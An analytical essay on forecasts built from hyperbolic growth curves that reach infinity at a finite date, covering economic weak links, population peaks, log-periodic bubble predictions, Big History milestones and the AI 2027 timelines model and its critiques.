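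The slower simulation has three versions, each with a different assumption about the distant future. In the first, machines eventually take over every task. In the second, the share left to people shrinks toward zero without reaching it. In the third, people keep 3% of tasks forever. With full automation, growth eventually explodes. With 3% left over, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their own tasks. But the three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so growth figures from those decades could not show whether any weak links are permanent.

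Weak links can also change the date. For the fast case, Jones and Tonetti try the date formula for simple hyperbolic growth, which gives a singularity in a little over 22 years with an exponent of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%. The full simulation takes about 40 years. The formula follows a single quantity, whereas in the full model both capital and ideas have to accumulate while people are still doing some of the tasks. An effect that slows growth from the beginning can postpone the steep rise by decades, while a cap that takes effect only near t* does not change its date.

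The inputs to these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and they call this measurement "heroic." They estimate that, at the task level, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation actually proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

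Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to the assumption of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is a good example of the other side. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. After that, the remaining bottlenecks would mostly be things like energy. (A hyperbola with Roodman's r of 1.55 and his date of 2047 also reaches 30% growth in 2040.)

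The two sides disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do the last essential tasks. Data that end by 2023 can't settle that, and a trend in software tasks is weak evidence about when machines could care for a confused patient or rewire an old building. Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, which seems too strong. If energy or land is essential and hard to replace (a low σ), a shortage of it would limit output just as a shortage of workers would. Sustained growth of 30% a year would need those inputs, or the efficiency of their use, to grow nearly as fast.

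Leaving out a bottleneck can make a forecast too high or too low, according to a speaker on Epoch After Hours, a podcast from the research group Epoch AI. The forecast can be too low if the bottleneck was already slowing growth when the data were collected, because a curve fitted to those data would underestimate growth once the bottleneck disappears.

### When explosion turns into collapse

The limits discussed so far slow or stop growth. A growing economy can also destroy something it depends on, and then output may fall. Roodman simulated this by adding natural resources to a model in which output pays for more labor, capital, skills and technology.

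In the original simulation, which starts with Stone Age technology, population at first falls because the economy can't support everybody. The economy then barely changes for centuries, starts to grow noticeably, and within a few more centuries goes to infinity. The version with resources starts with a plentiful stock of them, which production uses up and sunlight slowly replenishes.

At first, the slow growth of resources brings the takeoff forward by a thousand years. But once output shoots up, the economy uses resources far faster than sunlight can replace them, so the stock plunges and output falls with it.

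In the changed model, the takeoff still happens, though on a different date, but the rise is no longer permanent. A forecaster using only the original equations would have correctly expected an upheaval but misjudged its outcome. Roodman also concludes that an infinity in a model without resources is no reason to dismiss every model of accelerating growth, since adding one neglected factor can remove the infinity and keep the acceleration.

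The collapse is less convincing as a forecast. Roodman fixed how much damage each unit of output does, so people in the simulation never respond to shortages by switching to cleaner energy or using less. He treats the result as a sign of which way the system tends to move. A real economy might collapse, level off or find substitutes, depending on behavior that the model leaves out.

### A peak in place of infinity

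Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, adds a cut-off to the 1960 population formula. He plots the reciprocal of world population, which falls in a nearly straight line from about 1800 to 2000. Extended forward, the line would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 the data bend away above it. He therefore replaces the hyperbola C/(t* − t) with

N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²)

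where t* is 2030, C is 263 billion person-years and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ hardly matters and the two formulas agree. In 2030 the hyperbola is infinite, but the new formula gives C/τ, or about 8.2 billion people, and after that the population declines. The 32 years is half the width of the peak. The population is at about 71% of its maximum, or 5.8 billion, in both 1998 and 2062.

Yakovenko borrowed the square root from quantum physics, where it describes two energy levels that approach each other without crossing. He got τ by fitting the curve to the data and then linked it to the human lifespan. Under the formula, the growth rate cannot exceed 1/(2τ), which is 1/64 or about 1.6% a year, and 64 years is roughly a lifetime. The link is weak, because the world's population grew faster than that in the late 1960s, at about 2.1% a year.

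Other cut-offs fit the same hyperbola but imply a different future. The physicist Sergei Kapitza earlier applied a cut-off to the number of people added each year, which makes the population level off instead of falling. Yakovenko rejects that version because it puts the largest yearly increase at t*, whereas the actual increase peaked decades before 2030. This is a reasonable objection to Kapitza's curve, but it doesn't show that the population must peak in 2030.

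Demographers' projections put the peak much later.

| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | 8.23 billion | 2030 |
| Wood Mackenzie | 8.9 billion | 2053 |
| United Nations | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |

The UN figures come from its 2024 projections, which the UN still listed as its flagship edition in September 2026. Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) summarizes them. The earlier date comes from *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), in which the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie analyzes what could happen if birth rates keep falling quickly.

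The population, at about 8.3 billion, has already passed Yakovenko's maximum of 8.23 billion. He fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's, but at recent growth rates those would also have passed his maximum around the end of 2025. His growth rate is further off. His formula gives about 0.4% for 2026, while GlobeChart's *World Population & Demographics* puts the actual rate at 0.84%. For the population to peak in 2030, that rate would have to fall to zero in four years. At its average pace of decline since the late 1960s, it would reach zero around 2065. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that women still have 2.3 children on average, above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population steady in the long run.

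Yakovenko anticipated some of this. He writes that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history, and that the UN has been moving its expected peak earlier. The UN has also become more confident that the population will peak this century. In AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, the head of the UN's population division puts the chance at about 80%, up from around 30% a decade before. But a peak in the 2080s instead of 2030 means two billion more people, and the gap widens after the peak. Yakovenko's curve falls almost as steeply as it rose, to about four billion in 2090, when the UN expects more than ten billion.

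His curve is much better than the original hyperbola, and it follows the population closely from 1700 to 2023. It still goes wrong within a few years of the last data point, because the formula he chose, rather than births and deaths, determines the shape of the peak.

### When the limit is unknown

Often nobody knows which limit will take effect first. The analyst can then run the model with several cut-offs and see which predictions stay the same. The next table shows this comparison for the example with t* at year 20, listing when the quantity first reaches various multiples of its starting size.

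| Fastest possible growth | Twice | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling in 10 years | year 10.9 | year 34 | year 67 | year 101 |
| 30% a year | year 10 | year 18.7 | year 27 | year 36 |
| One doubling a year | year 10 | year 18 | year 21.4 | year 24.7 |
| One doubling a month | year 10 | year 18 | year 19.8 | year 20.1 |
| No limit | year 10 | year 18 | year 19.8 | year 19.98 |

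The first doubling comes at about year 10 in every row, so a forecaster can predict it without knowing the cap, provided the growth is hyperbolic. Tenfold growth by year 19 requires only that growth of 30% a year is possible. Thousandfold growth could come at year 20 or year 101, and a forecaster who gives a single date for it is mostly guessing the cap.

The cut-offs should cover the range that informed people defend, including at least one close to today's growth rate. They should also include different kinds of limit, since a ceiling, a cap and a depleted resource lead to very different futures after t*. If a neglected effect is already slowing growth, the analyst has to put it into the equation and fit the curve again, rather than just add a cap at the end.

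The same method works for Roodman's straight line through world output, which reaches infinity in 2047.

| Fastest possible growth | Year the cap takes effect | World output in 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 2028 | $1 quadrillion |
| 30% a year | 2040 | $6 quadrillion |
| 100% a year | 2044 | $34 quadrillion |

Even the lowest of these figures is about 13 times 2019 output. But all three assume the economy stays on the line until the cap takes effect, and growth in the 2010s was already too slow for that.

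## What the date says about the future: the competing readings

If a growth curve reaches infinity in 2050 but the quantity it describes cannot be infinite, growth must leave the curve before then. It could do so next year or in 2049, and it could slow so gently that nobody notices for a decade. Many writers also claim that the break will be abrupt or momentous, but that needs its own evidence.

Most people who have thought about singularity dates accept the first claim, but they disagree about the second and about whether we can infer anything else about the future from the date.

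### A warning of abrupt change

Johansen and Sornette think a singularity signals an abrupt change of regime near t*. This has some support in physics, where a shock wave forms almost exactly when the simplified equation predicts. Johansen and Sornette estimated dates for world population and several economic series, and concluded that all of them will go through a single transition in 2052 ± 10.

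Smooth curves had given them later dates, 2078 for population and about 2067 for two American stock indices, which they considered unreliable. They therefore added oscillations:

N = A + B(t* − t)^m + C(t* − t)^m × cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)

The first two terms describe the smooth acceleration, and the third describes swings around it. Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left, each swing is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, about 2.8 for population. For example, a crest 280 years before t* is followed by crests 100 and 36 years before it. The crests get closer together as they approach t*, so an analyst can also estimate the date from their spacing if several are visible.

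Ide and Sornette, in *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, explain how such swings might arise. Positive feedback pushes a quantity up ever faster, while a restoring force pulls it back toward a sustainable level. The quantity overshoots in both directions, and the swings quicken as they grow. In a stock market, traders who follow trends create the positive feedback, while investors who sell what looks expensive provide the restoring force.

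When the model included oscillations, the best fit to the population data put the singularity at 2056, and the typical error fell to about a quarter of the smooth curve's. Johansen and Sornette then repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, dropping or adding points at either end. Seven gave dates within 2052 ± 10. A fit to two centuries of the Dow Jones stock index gave 2053.

This agreement is the best evidence for their date, but it is weaker than it looks. A second solution for the same population data gave 2079, far outside the stated range. The data cover only about three and a half swings, and more than one of those depends on four population estimates, for the years 0, 1000, 1250 and 1500. For the Dow, they kept only fits whose parameters resembled those of earlier crashes.

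The forecasts have done badly so far. With its published parameters, the best population formula gives roughly 14 billion people for 2026, but the actual number is about 8.3 billion. The Dow was supposed to reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, although Johansen and Sornette advised readers to be very skeptical of the later part of the curve. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it has not come near 100,000.

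Johansen and Sornette knew in 2001 that population growth was already slowing. They attributed the slowdown to friction, which rounds off every real singularity. Growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the singularity they predicted, and 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. But that percentage depends on where the series starts, and it rises to about a third if the series starts in 1800. By 1970 the population had also doubled fewer than four times since the year 0, and the curve still had infinitely many doublings to come. It is hard to say what would count as a failed prediction if a break 80 years early does not.

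### The same method on financial bubbles

Markets allow thousands of trials of the formula, compared with only one for world population. Sornette's group fits the same formula to the logarithm of an asset's price, with m between 0 and 1. The price then stays finite at t*, and only its growth rate becomes infinite. The group interprets t* as the most likely time for a bubble to end, whether in a crash or just a leveling off.

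In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues give a simple example of how the dating works. From 1994 to 1997, the gaps between four major lows in the S&P 500 index were 403, 182 and 97 days. Each gap was about half the previous one, so the next low was due after about 48 days. It came after 44, in October 1997. The same pattern implied another low about 20 days later, and perhaps one 9 days after that, but neither occurred.

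Several forecasts made in advance can be compared with what happened:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Japanese government bonds crash at the end of May 1995 | No crash |
| US stocks fall in October 1997 | A sharp fall, then a new high about a month later |
| US stocks fall strongly from early 2003 until the first half of 2004 | About 40% higher in June 2004 than in September 2002 |
| US house prices change course by mid-2006 | Peaked early in 2006 |
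| Oil prices turn in mid-2008 | Turned within the predicted window |
| The Swiss franc's rise ends in 2011 | Ended within the predicted window |

The last three come from Sornette and Cauwels, who describe their own group's successes. Laloux and colleagues disclosed the first because one of them had spent $1 million of his fund's money on options that would pay off in a crash. He avoided a loss only by carefully trading out of the position.

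Sornette and Zhou made the third forecast in September 2002, in *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent*. *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* maintained the forecast the following May. In October 2003, Zhou and Sornette's *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"* found signs that the downward pattern had ended in dollars but was continuing in euros and pounds. By June 2004 the index was more than 10% above its September 2002 level in euros too.

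The group began sealing its forecasts so that nobody could pick out only the successes afterward. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) published a digital fingerprint of each forecast, a code that would no longer match if the document was changed, and revealed the forecasts six months later. Of the four assets in the first round, Brazilian stocks and gold changed course within the predicted windows. A bond index had turned just before the forecast, and cotton showed no clear change.

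In the third and much larger round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) gave dates for 25 assets in a later volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. They scored the results themselves on a scale they called "somewhat subjective," and gave the top mark to at least 15 of the dated windows. But 20 of the assets had a major correction within three days of the last data point, so the experiment was closer to one trial than to 25. The windows were also typically about seven weeks long, and 21 of them opened before the data ended. Nobody had worked out how often an ordinary asset would dip in such a window by chance.

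An outside test supports the same conclusion. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) examined 11 crashes of Hong Kong's main stock index between 1970 and 2008. The best fit had parameters in the required ranges before seven of them. But six of those seven were among the eight crashes that Johansen and Sornette had studied before setting the ranges. The formula passed for only one of the other three. That was the 2007 crash, for which the fitted date was exactly right, although the test used all the data up to the peak. The study also rejects the proposed mechanism, which requires the expected price to keep rising throughout a bubble, because the curve fell at some point in 18 of 30 earlier published fits.

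Supporters also make a statistical argument. *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* reports that the pattern almost never appeared in about 100,000 years of simulated trading. This suggests that real prices differ from the simulated ones, but it doesn't show how often the pattern appears in real markets when no crash follows. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* adds tests on 20 years of Hong Kong data. A critic's reply, *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, argues that nobody can reproduce such results while the details of the method stay secret. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) maintains that the formula does predict in advance when carefully calibrated.

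*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) offers a sensible compromise. In its simulations of failing networks, the method gives early and accurate dates when the process contains these shrinking swings, but the curve can still fit closely without them and give false confidence in the date. The study recommends checking for several clearly visible cycles before trusting a date. Population data with three and a half swings, one of them barely sampled, would probably fail that check.

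### Innovation as an escape

Johansen and Sornette say that no further innovation of the familiar kind can avert the transition, because innovation is what drives growth toward the singularity. Luis Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and three colleagues argue almost the opposite in "Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities" (2007). In their data, a city with twice the population of another pays about 2.2 times the total wages and produces about 2.4 times as many patents. If a city spends what it produces on upkeep and growth, its population follows

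dN/dt = aN^β − bN

where b is the cost of upkeep and β is above 1. Once the city is large enough for the first term to outweigh the second, its population heads for infinity at a finite date. Since resources would run out first, it faces stagnation or collapse unless a major innovation resets the process. Each new cycle starts with a larger city and leaves less time, so the innovations must come faster and faster. As evidence, the paper points to New York, which grew in successive bursts.

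This reading would explain why the world has survived earlier singularities, but it is unclear how a reset postpones the singularity. If upkeep is small, the growth rate multiplied by the time left is 1/(β − 1), as for any hyperbola, so the date can move later only if growth slows or β changes. An innovation that only made the city more productive would raise *a* and bring the singularity closer. A reset has to slow growth before a new acceleration can begin.

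The scaling law itself is also in doubt. Cosma Shalizi, in "Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies" (2011), reanalyzed income and output in American cities and found that the data could not distinguish a power law from logarithmic growth in output per person. If output per person rises with the logarithm of population, total output is proportional to N log N, which fails the integral test for a singularity, so there would be no singularity to avoid. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy (2018) followed traffic delays in about a hundred American cities over three decades and found that, as individual cities grew, their delays did not follow the curve suggested by comparing small and large cities. A law of the form N^β, measured across cities at one moment, may therefore not predict well how any one of them will grow.

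Neither study tests whether major innovations come faster and faster. A fair test would need a list of innovations drawn up without looking at the growth curve. Without one, supporters can fit the theory to almost any history. For example, New York had only 12% more residents within its city limits in 2020 than in 1950, which they could call stagnation, a reset or a delay before the next burst.

### A sign of instability

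Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as evidence that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast of an event on that date. He thinks output "might someday spike or plunge", or do both. In his model, steady growth is a rare balance between explosion and decay.

Two unstable economies follow the growth equation with r = 2, and one starts 10% larger. The smaller one would reach infinity in year 50, and the larger one in about year 45.5. By year 45, the smaller economy has grown to 10 times its original size, and the larger one is 11 times the size of the smaller. Under exponential growth, the gap would have stayed at 10%, and with r below 1 it would have shrunk. In an unstable economy, a plague or an early invention can therefore matter more and more over time.

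This seems the most reasonable way to use Roodman's model, because it holds even though the prediction of infinity fails. It also implies that forecasters should allow for a wider range of futures than a steady trend suggests. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another growth explosion.

However, the instability may exist only in the model. Zaccone and colleagues, for example, found negative feedback that pulls a population back toward its path after a shock. American output per person also grew at a fairly stable rate for two centuries, which is a long time for an unstable system to stay near its balance point. Roodman answers that the slower, steadier growth of recent decades may be only a pause, which nobody can yet rule out.

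### A threshold in the history of everything

Big History is a field that tells the story of the universe, life and human society as one continuous process. Some of its writers think the process is speeding up toward a threshold comparable to the origin of life or the invention of farming. Bellina and colleagues give the formulas behind this idea, which come from two lists of milestones:

- 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones a year, from a list of 27 events
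- 1.886/(2027 − t) milestones a year, from a list of 20.

The two dates are only two years apart, although different people compiled the lists and each hyperbola covers billions of years. Believers see this as strong evidence of a single underlying law.

But the compilers chose the events by hand, and one natural way of choosing them produces a hyperbola regardless of what really happened. Suppose somebody in the year 2000 picks three important events from each of three periods: 10,000 to 1,000 years ago, 1,000 to 100 years ago, and 100 to 10 years ago. Each period is a tenth as long as the one before, so the events appear to come ten times as often. The result is roughly a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2000. People remember the recent past in more detail, so they tend to choose this way without meaning to. Both lists date from the early 2000s, which may be why their singularities fall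 close together and within a few decades of that time.

Theodore Modis reduced the influence of personal taste by combining lists from several sources into the one with 27 events. That doesn't solve the problem, because all the sources were written at roughly the same time. Modis himself has argued that the singularity cannot happen.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one event and when it occurred. The longer list counts the fall of Rome and the invention of zero as one event. Bellina and colleagues' version dates the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA to 1970, 50 years before 2020, although all three were known by 1953. The dates look about 20 years too late, probably because the original list counted back from 2000. If so, correcting them would move the singularity in their fit from 2058 to about 2038.

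This reading can be tested soon. By the first formula, milestones as important as the Industrial Revolution should now be arriving about every year and a half, and by 2028 about every six months. An AI enthusiast could probably name enough candidates, and a skeptic might accept none of them, so the test will be useful only if both sides first agree on what counts as a milestone.

### A date with no limits in it

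Bellina and colleagues think the date has almost no bearing on when growth will slow, calling the singularity "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". Growth slows because of limits, such as a shortage of resources, and their equations don't include any.

Suppose the populations of two planets have followed the same hyperbola for a thousand years, and t* is twenty years away. One planet has enough food for twice its present population, and the other has enough for a thousand times as many. The first population leaves the curve within about ten years, and the second leaves it about a week before t*. An observer could not tell from their shared history which planet is which.

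They also warn against reading too much into coincidences. An earlier study had fitted a hyperbola to world output per person and found a singularity in 2005, three years before the financial crisis. This is only weak support for Johansen and Sornette's reading, because the world economy has had a serious downturn roughly once a decade since the 1970s, so a date chosen at random has a better than even chance of falling within three years of one.

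Bellina and colleagues' argument goes slightly too far if it means that the date is useless. If a quantity cannot be infinite, t* is still the latest date at which it can leave the curve. Forecasters can also use t* to estimate when growth will become dramatic, if they know from other evidence that the limits are far away. That evidence is usually missing for population and economic output, and the argument is right in those cases.

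### Which readings could turn out wrong

The readings lead to different expectations, though some of them are vague.

| Reading | Before t* | At t* | After t* | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change | Ever shorter swings, then some rounding off | A change of regime, in about 2042–2062 | A very different society | No marked change by 2062 |
| Innovation resets | Bursts of growth, each ending in a reset | Collapse, if no innovation came in time | After a reset, another burst with less time | Major innovations that come further apart while growth continues |
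| Instability | A boom, a collapse or both | Nothing special | The same | A century or more of steady growth |
| Big History threshold | More and more frequent milestones | A threshold in about 2027–2029 | A new stage of history | Nothing comparable by the early 2030s |
| Uninformative date | A slowdown whenever a limit takes effect | Nothing special | The equation has no answer | Trends that usually break close to t* |

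The Big History and abrupt-change readings give the clearest dates, so they should be the easiest to refute, but their supporters can protect them by loosening the definition of a threshold or a transition. Johansen and Sornette's possible futures include a severe recession, an economy in balance with nature, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the colonization of other planets. Because these outcomes are so varied, a critic would have trouble proving that the predicted transition had not begun.

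The instability reading is harder to refute because it predicts no date and allows almost any path except a steady one. Innovation resets could be tested, but only with an independent list of innovations.

The last row of the table suggests a better test than waiting for any single date. Researchers could collect many series that once followed a hyperbola, choosing them without regard to what happened next, then estimate t* for each from the early data and record when the trend broke and how sharply. Breaks clustered near t* would be good evidence for Johansen and Sornette, while breaks scattered between the last data point and t* would mean Bellina and colleagues were right. The series would also have to be reasonably independent, unlike the 25 assets that mostly dipped together in November 2010.

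### What the population break was like

World population is the only long hyperbolic trend that we have already seen break. It broke decades before t*, which confirms the claim that the trend must break by that date.

The slowdown in population growth is much weaker evidence for the claim that the break will be dramatic. The growth rate took more than half a century to fall by a little over half, and the population more than doubled in that time.

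Johansen and Sornette would reply that half a century is short compared with two thousand years. The change also looks more dramatic by other measures. The average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the 1960s to 2.3 now, which has transformed family life in much of the world. A forecast of a dramatic break should therefore say which quantity will change, by how much and how quickly, and "an abrupt transition around 2052" doesn't specify any of these.

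One gradual break doesn't prove that others will be gradual. Population changes slowly because today's children will have children of their own over the coming decades, even if families keep getting smaller. A share price has no such inertia and can fall by a fifth in a day, as American stocks did in October 1987. AI progress might slow over years if good ideas became scarce, or within months if companies lost access to chips. The same hyperbola could precede any of these breaks, so forecasters have to study what could stop the growth to know how sharp the break will be.

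## Using and reporting a forecast whose curve has a singularity

Forecasters usually publish a singular curve as one part of a larger forecast whose headline is the date of a finite milestone, so readers may not know the curve is there. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tell a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over an AI company's programming in early 2027 and far surpass people by the end of that year. Almost a million people visited the story's website within weeks. One of the two statistical models behind the forecast gave 45% of its weight to a curve that, at the model's central settings, becomes infinite in about January 2029.

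### Doublings that shrink by a tenth

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the story, estimates when an AI company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons (how long humans need for the tasks an AI can complete) until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland set that horizon at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic at one and a half months.

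They also had to choose how the horizon would grow. They gave 45% of the weight to a constant doubling time, 10% to slower growth and 45% to a superexponential option, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The central settings start with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The next doubling takes 4.05 months, the one after that about 3.65, and so on. The time for infinitely many doublings is

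4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) months.

If S is the sum in the brackets, multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same list without its first term, so 0.9S = S − 1 and S = 10. All the doublings together therefore take 45 months, ten times as long as the first. In general, if the first doubling takes T₀ and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, then t* = T₀/α.

| Doublings | Horizon | Months if each takes 10% less | Months if each takes 4.5 |
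|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29.3 | 45 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 39.5 | 90 |
| 50 | 141 billion working years | 44.8 | 225 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 45 | Never |

The horizon after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), which is hyperbolic growth with an r of about 1.15.

Each simulation stops when the horizon reaches the forecaster's threshold, so the forecast never uses the infinite value. The approaching singularity still affects the result, however. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant but less than eight months if it shrinks with each doubling.

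### A start at 15 nanoseconds

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. When titotal used the superexponential formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number, because after t* the formula raises a negative number to a fractional power.

The time to infinity, T₀/α, does not depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that starts with a horizon of one nanosecond reaches infinity in the same month as one that starts at 15 minutes. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

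The two kinds of curve probably explain this odd result. The cut adds about 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months. The simulations without a singularity reached the threshold much later, which pushed back the median, while the others reached it only slightly later, which kept the peak in place.

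The date is much more sensitive to α, which the original model fixed at 10% in every simulation. With an α of 5% the singularity is 90 months away, and with 15% it is 30 months away. The data did not determine α, and titotal fitted the same horizons almost equally well with a curve on which the horizon reaches only a few months by 2030. Titotal accepted that a curve that becomes infinite could be a fair approximation over a short period, but objected that nobody had given good evidence for this one.

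### What the forecasters defended and what they conceded

The forecasters replied that the nanosecond test changes the starting horizon but wrongly leaves the first doubling time the same. They think doublings get easier because the AI systems become more capable, so a system with a far shorter horizon should take far longer to double it. By their rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the singularity would be about 163 years away. This answers the test, but it isn't evidence that each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before.

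The forecasters gave two main arguments for that. One is that the horizon should eventually become infinite. However, that could happen in a single jump after years of steady doubling. The forecasters think a gradual approach is more likely, but that is a guess about the shape of the curve.

They also argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, and there are many separate things to know. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes getting better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These skills apply repeatedly within a long project, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks together. Titotal objects that AI systems learn from examples, and there are many more tutorials for a week's work than for a year's.

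The skills argument is plausible for very long tasks, but the model applied its 10% from 15 minutes upward. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve, he found the curve too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. All of METR's measurements at the time were in the range where he expected little effect.

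The forecasters also conceded several mistakes. The most important concerned how much AI systems speed up AI research. The model started with a speed-up of 1.1 times and ended with 8.5 times, and the code used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06, as the halfway value. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gain above 1, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5 and gives a halfway speed-up of 1.87. Correcting this error moved the median forecast nine months later. The forecasters also admitted that a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trend had not come from the model, and that its code contained another error.

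According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the corrections together moved the time-horizon method's median, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These figures are not the group's whole forecast. Lifland had already put his overall median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

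### Later models and late 2026

In December 2025, the group replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model's medians for full automation of coding were three to five years later than before, mainly because it assumed less help from AI in the years before full automation. It kept the assumption that each doubling is shorter than the last, with a central reduction of 8% instead of 10%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this one setting could move the new model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The new model has 33 settings, while METR's alternative has eight.

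By August 2026, the group no longer relied mainly on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation would come at an uplift of about 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. This simple version has no singularity, and raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months.

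Meanwhile, the group was comparing the story with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. They later revised this to about 75%, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%.

Then METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself, which is five months ahead of the story. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

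Others doubt that the acceleration will lead so far so soon. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers to a similar question imply a factor of only about 1.3. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that the findings make a self-accelerating feedback loop moderately more likely, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap progress at several times today's pace.

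METR's report is good evidence of acceleration, although Anthropic redacted much of its basis. It is not evidence for the curve in the 2025 model, because the pace could double once whether growth is heading for a cap, a new steady rate or a singularity. The horizons don't show which of these is happening either. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that they doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110 days. This looks like the shrinking series, whose first five doublings take 112 days each on average, except that the doubling time apparently stopped shrinking during 2026.

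The two curves are still close together. Twenty months after the start, the superexponential curve is at 12 hours and the constant-doubling curve is at 5.4 hours, a gap no wider than the possible systematic error in METR's human times. After 40 months, the superexponential value is about 4,000 times the constant-doubling value.

### Why an average fails

A forecaster who isn't sure of t* might run many simulations and report the average. If the curve has a singularity, that average can be infinite even when nearly all the simulations give ordinary values.

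Suppose a quantity's size is C/(t* − t), and t* is equally likely to fall anywhere from year 10 to year 30. At year 10, the time left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 years. The middle value is 10 years, so the median size is C/10. The mean is

(1/20) × ∫ C/u du, taken from u = 0 to u = 20,

where u is the time left, and this integral is infinite.

To see why, divide the possibilities into bands. The chance that 10 to 20 years are left is one in two, the chance that 5 to 10 are left is one in four, the chance that 2.5 to 5 are left is one in eight, and so on. Each band is half as likely as the one before, but the sizes in it are twice as large. Each band therefore adds about 0.035C to the mean, and because there are infinitely many bands, the mean is infinite.

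The simulated average will still be finite, because no simulation lands exactly on t* = 10, but its value depends mostly on the number of simulations. Each tenfold increase in that number typically raises the average by about 0.12C, which is more than the median itself.

Putting a ceiling on the quantity makes the mean finite but not very informative. The table takes C as 100.

| Ceiling | Median at year 10 | Mean at year 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 |
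|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 31 | 5% |
| 1 million | 10 | 66 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 101 | 5% |
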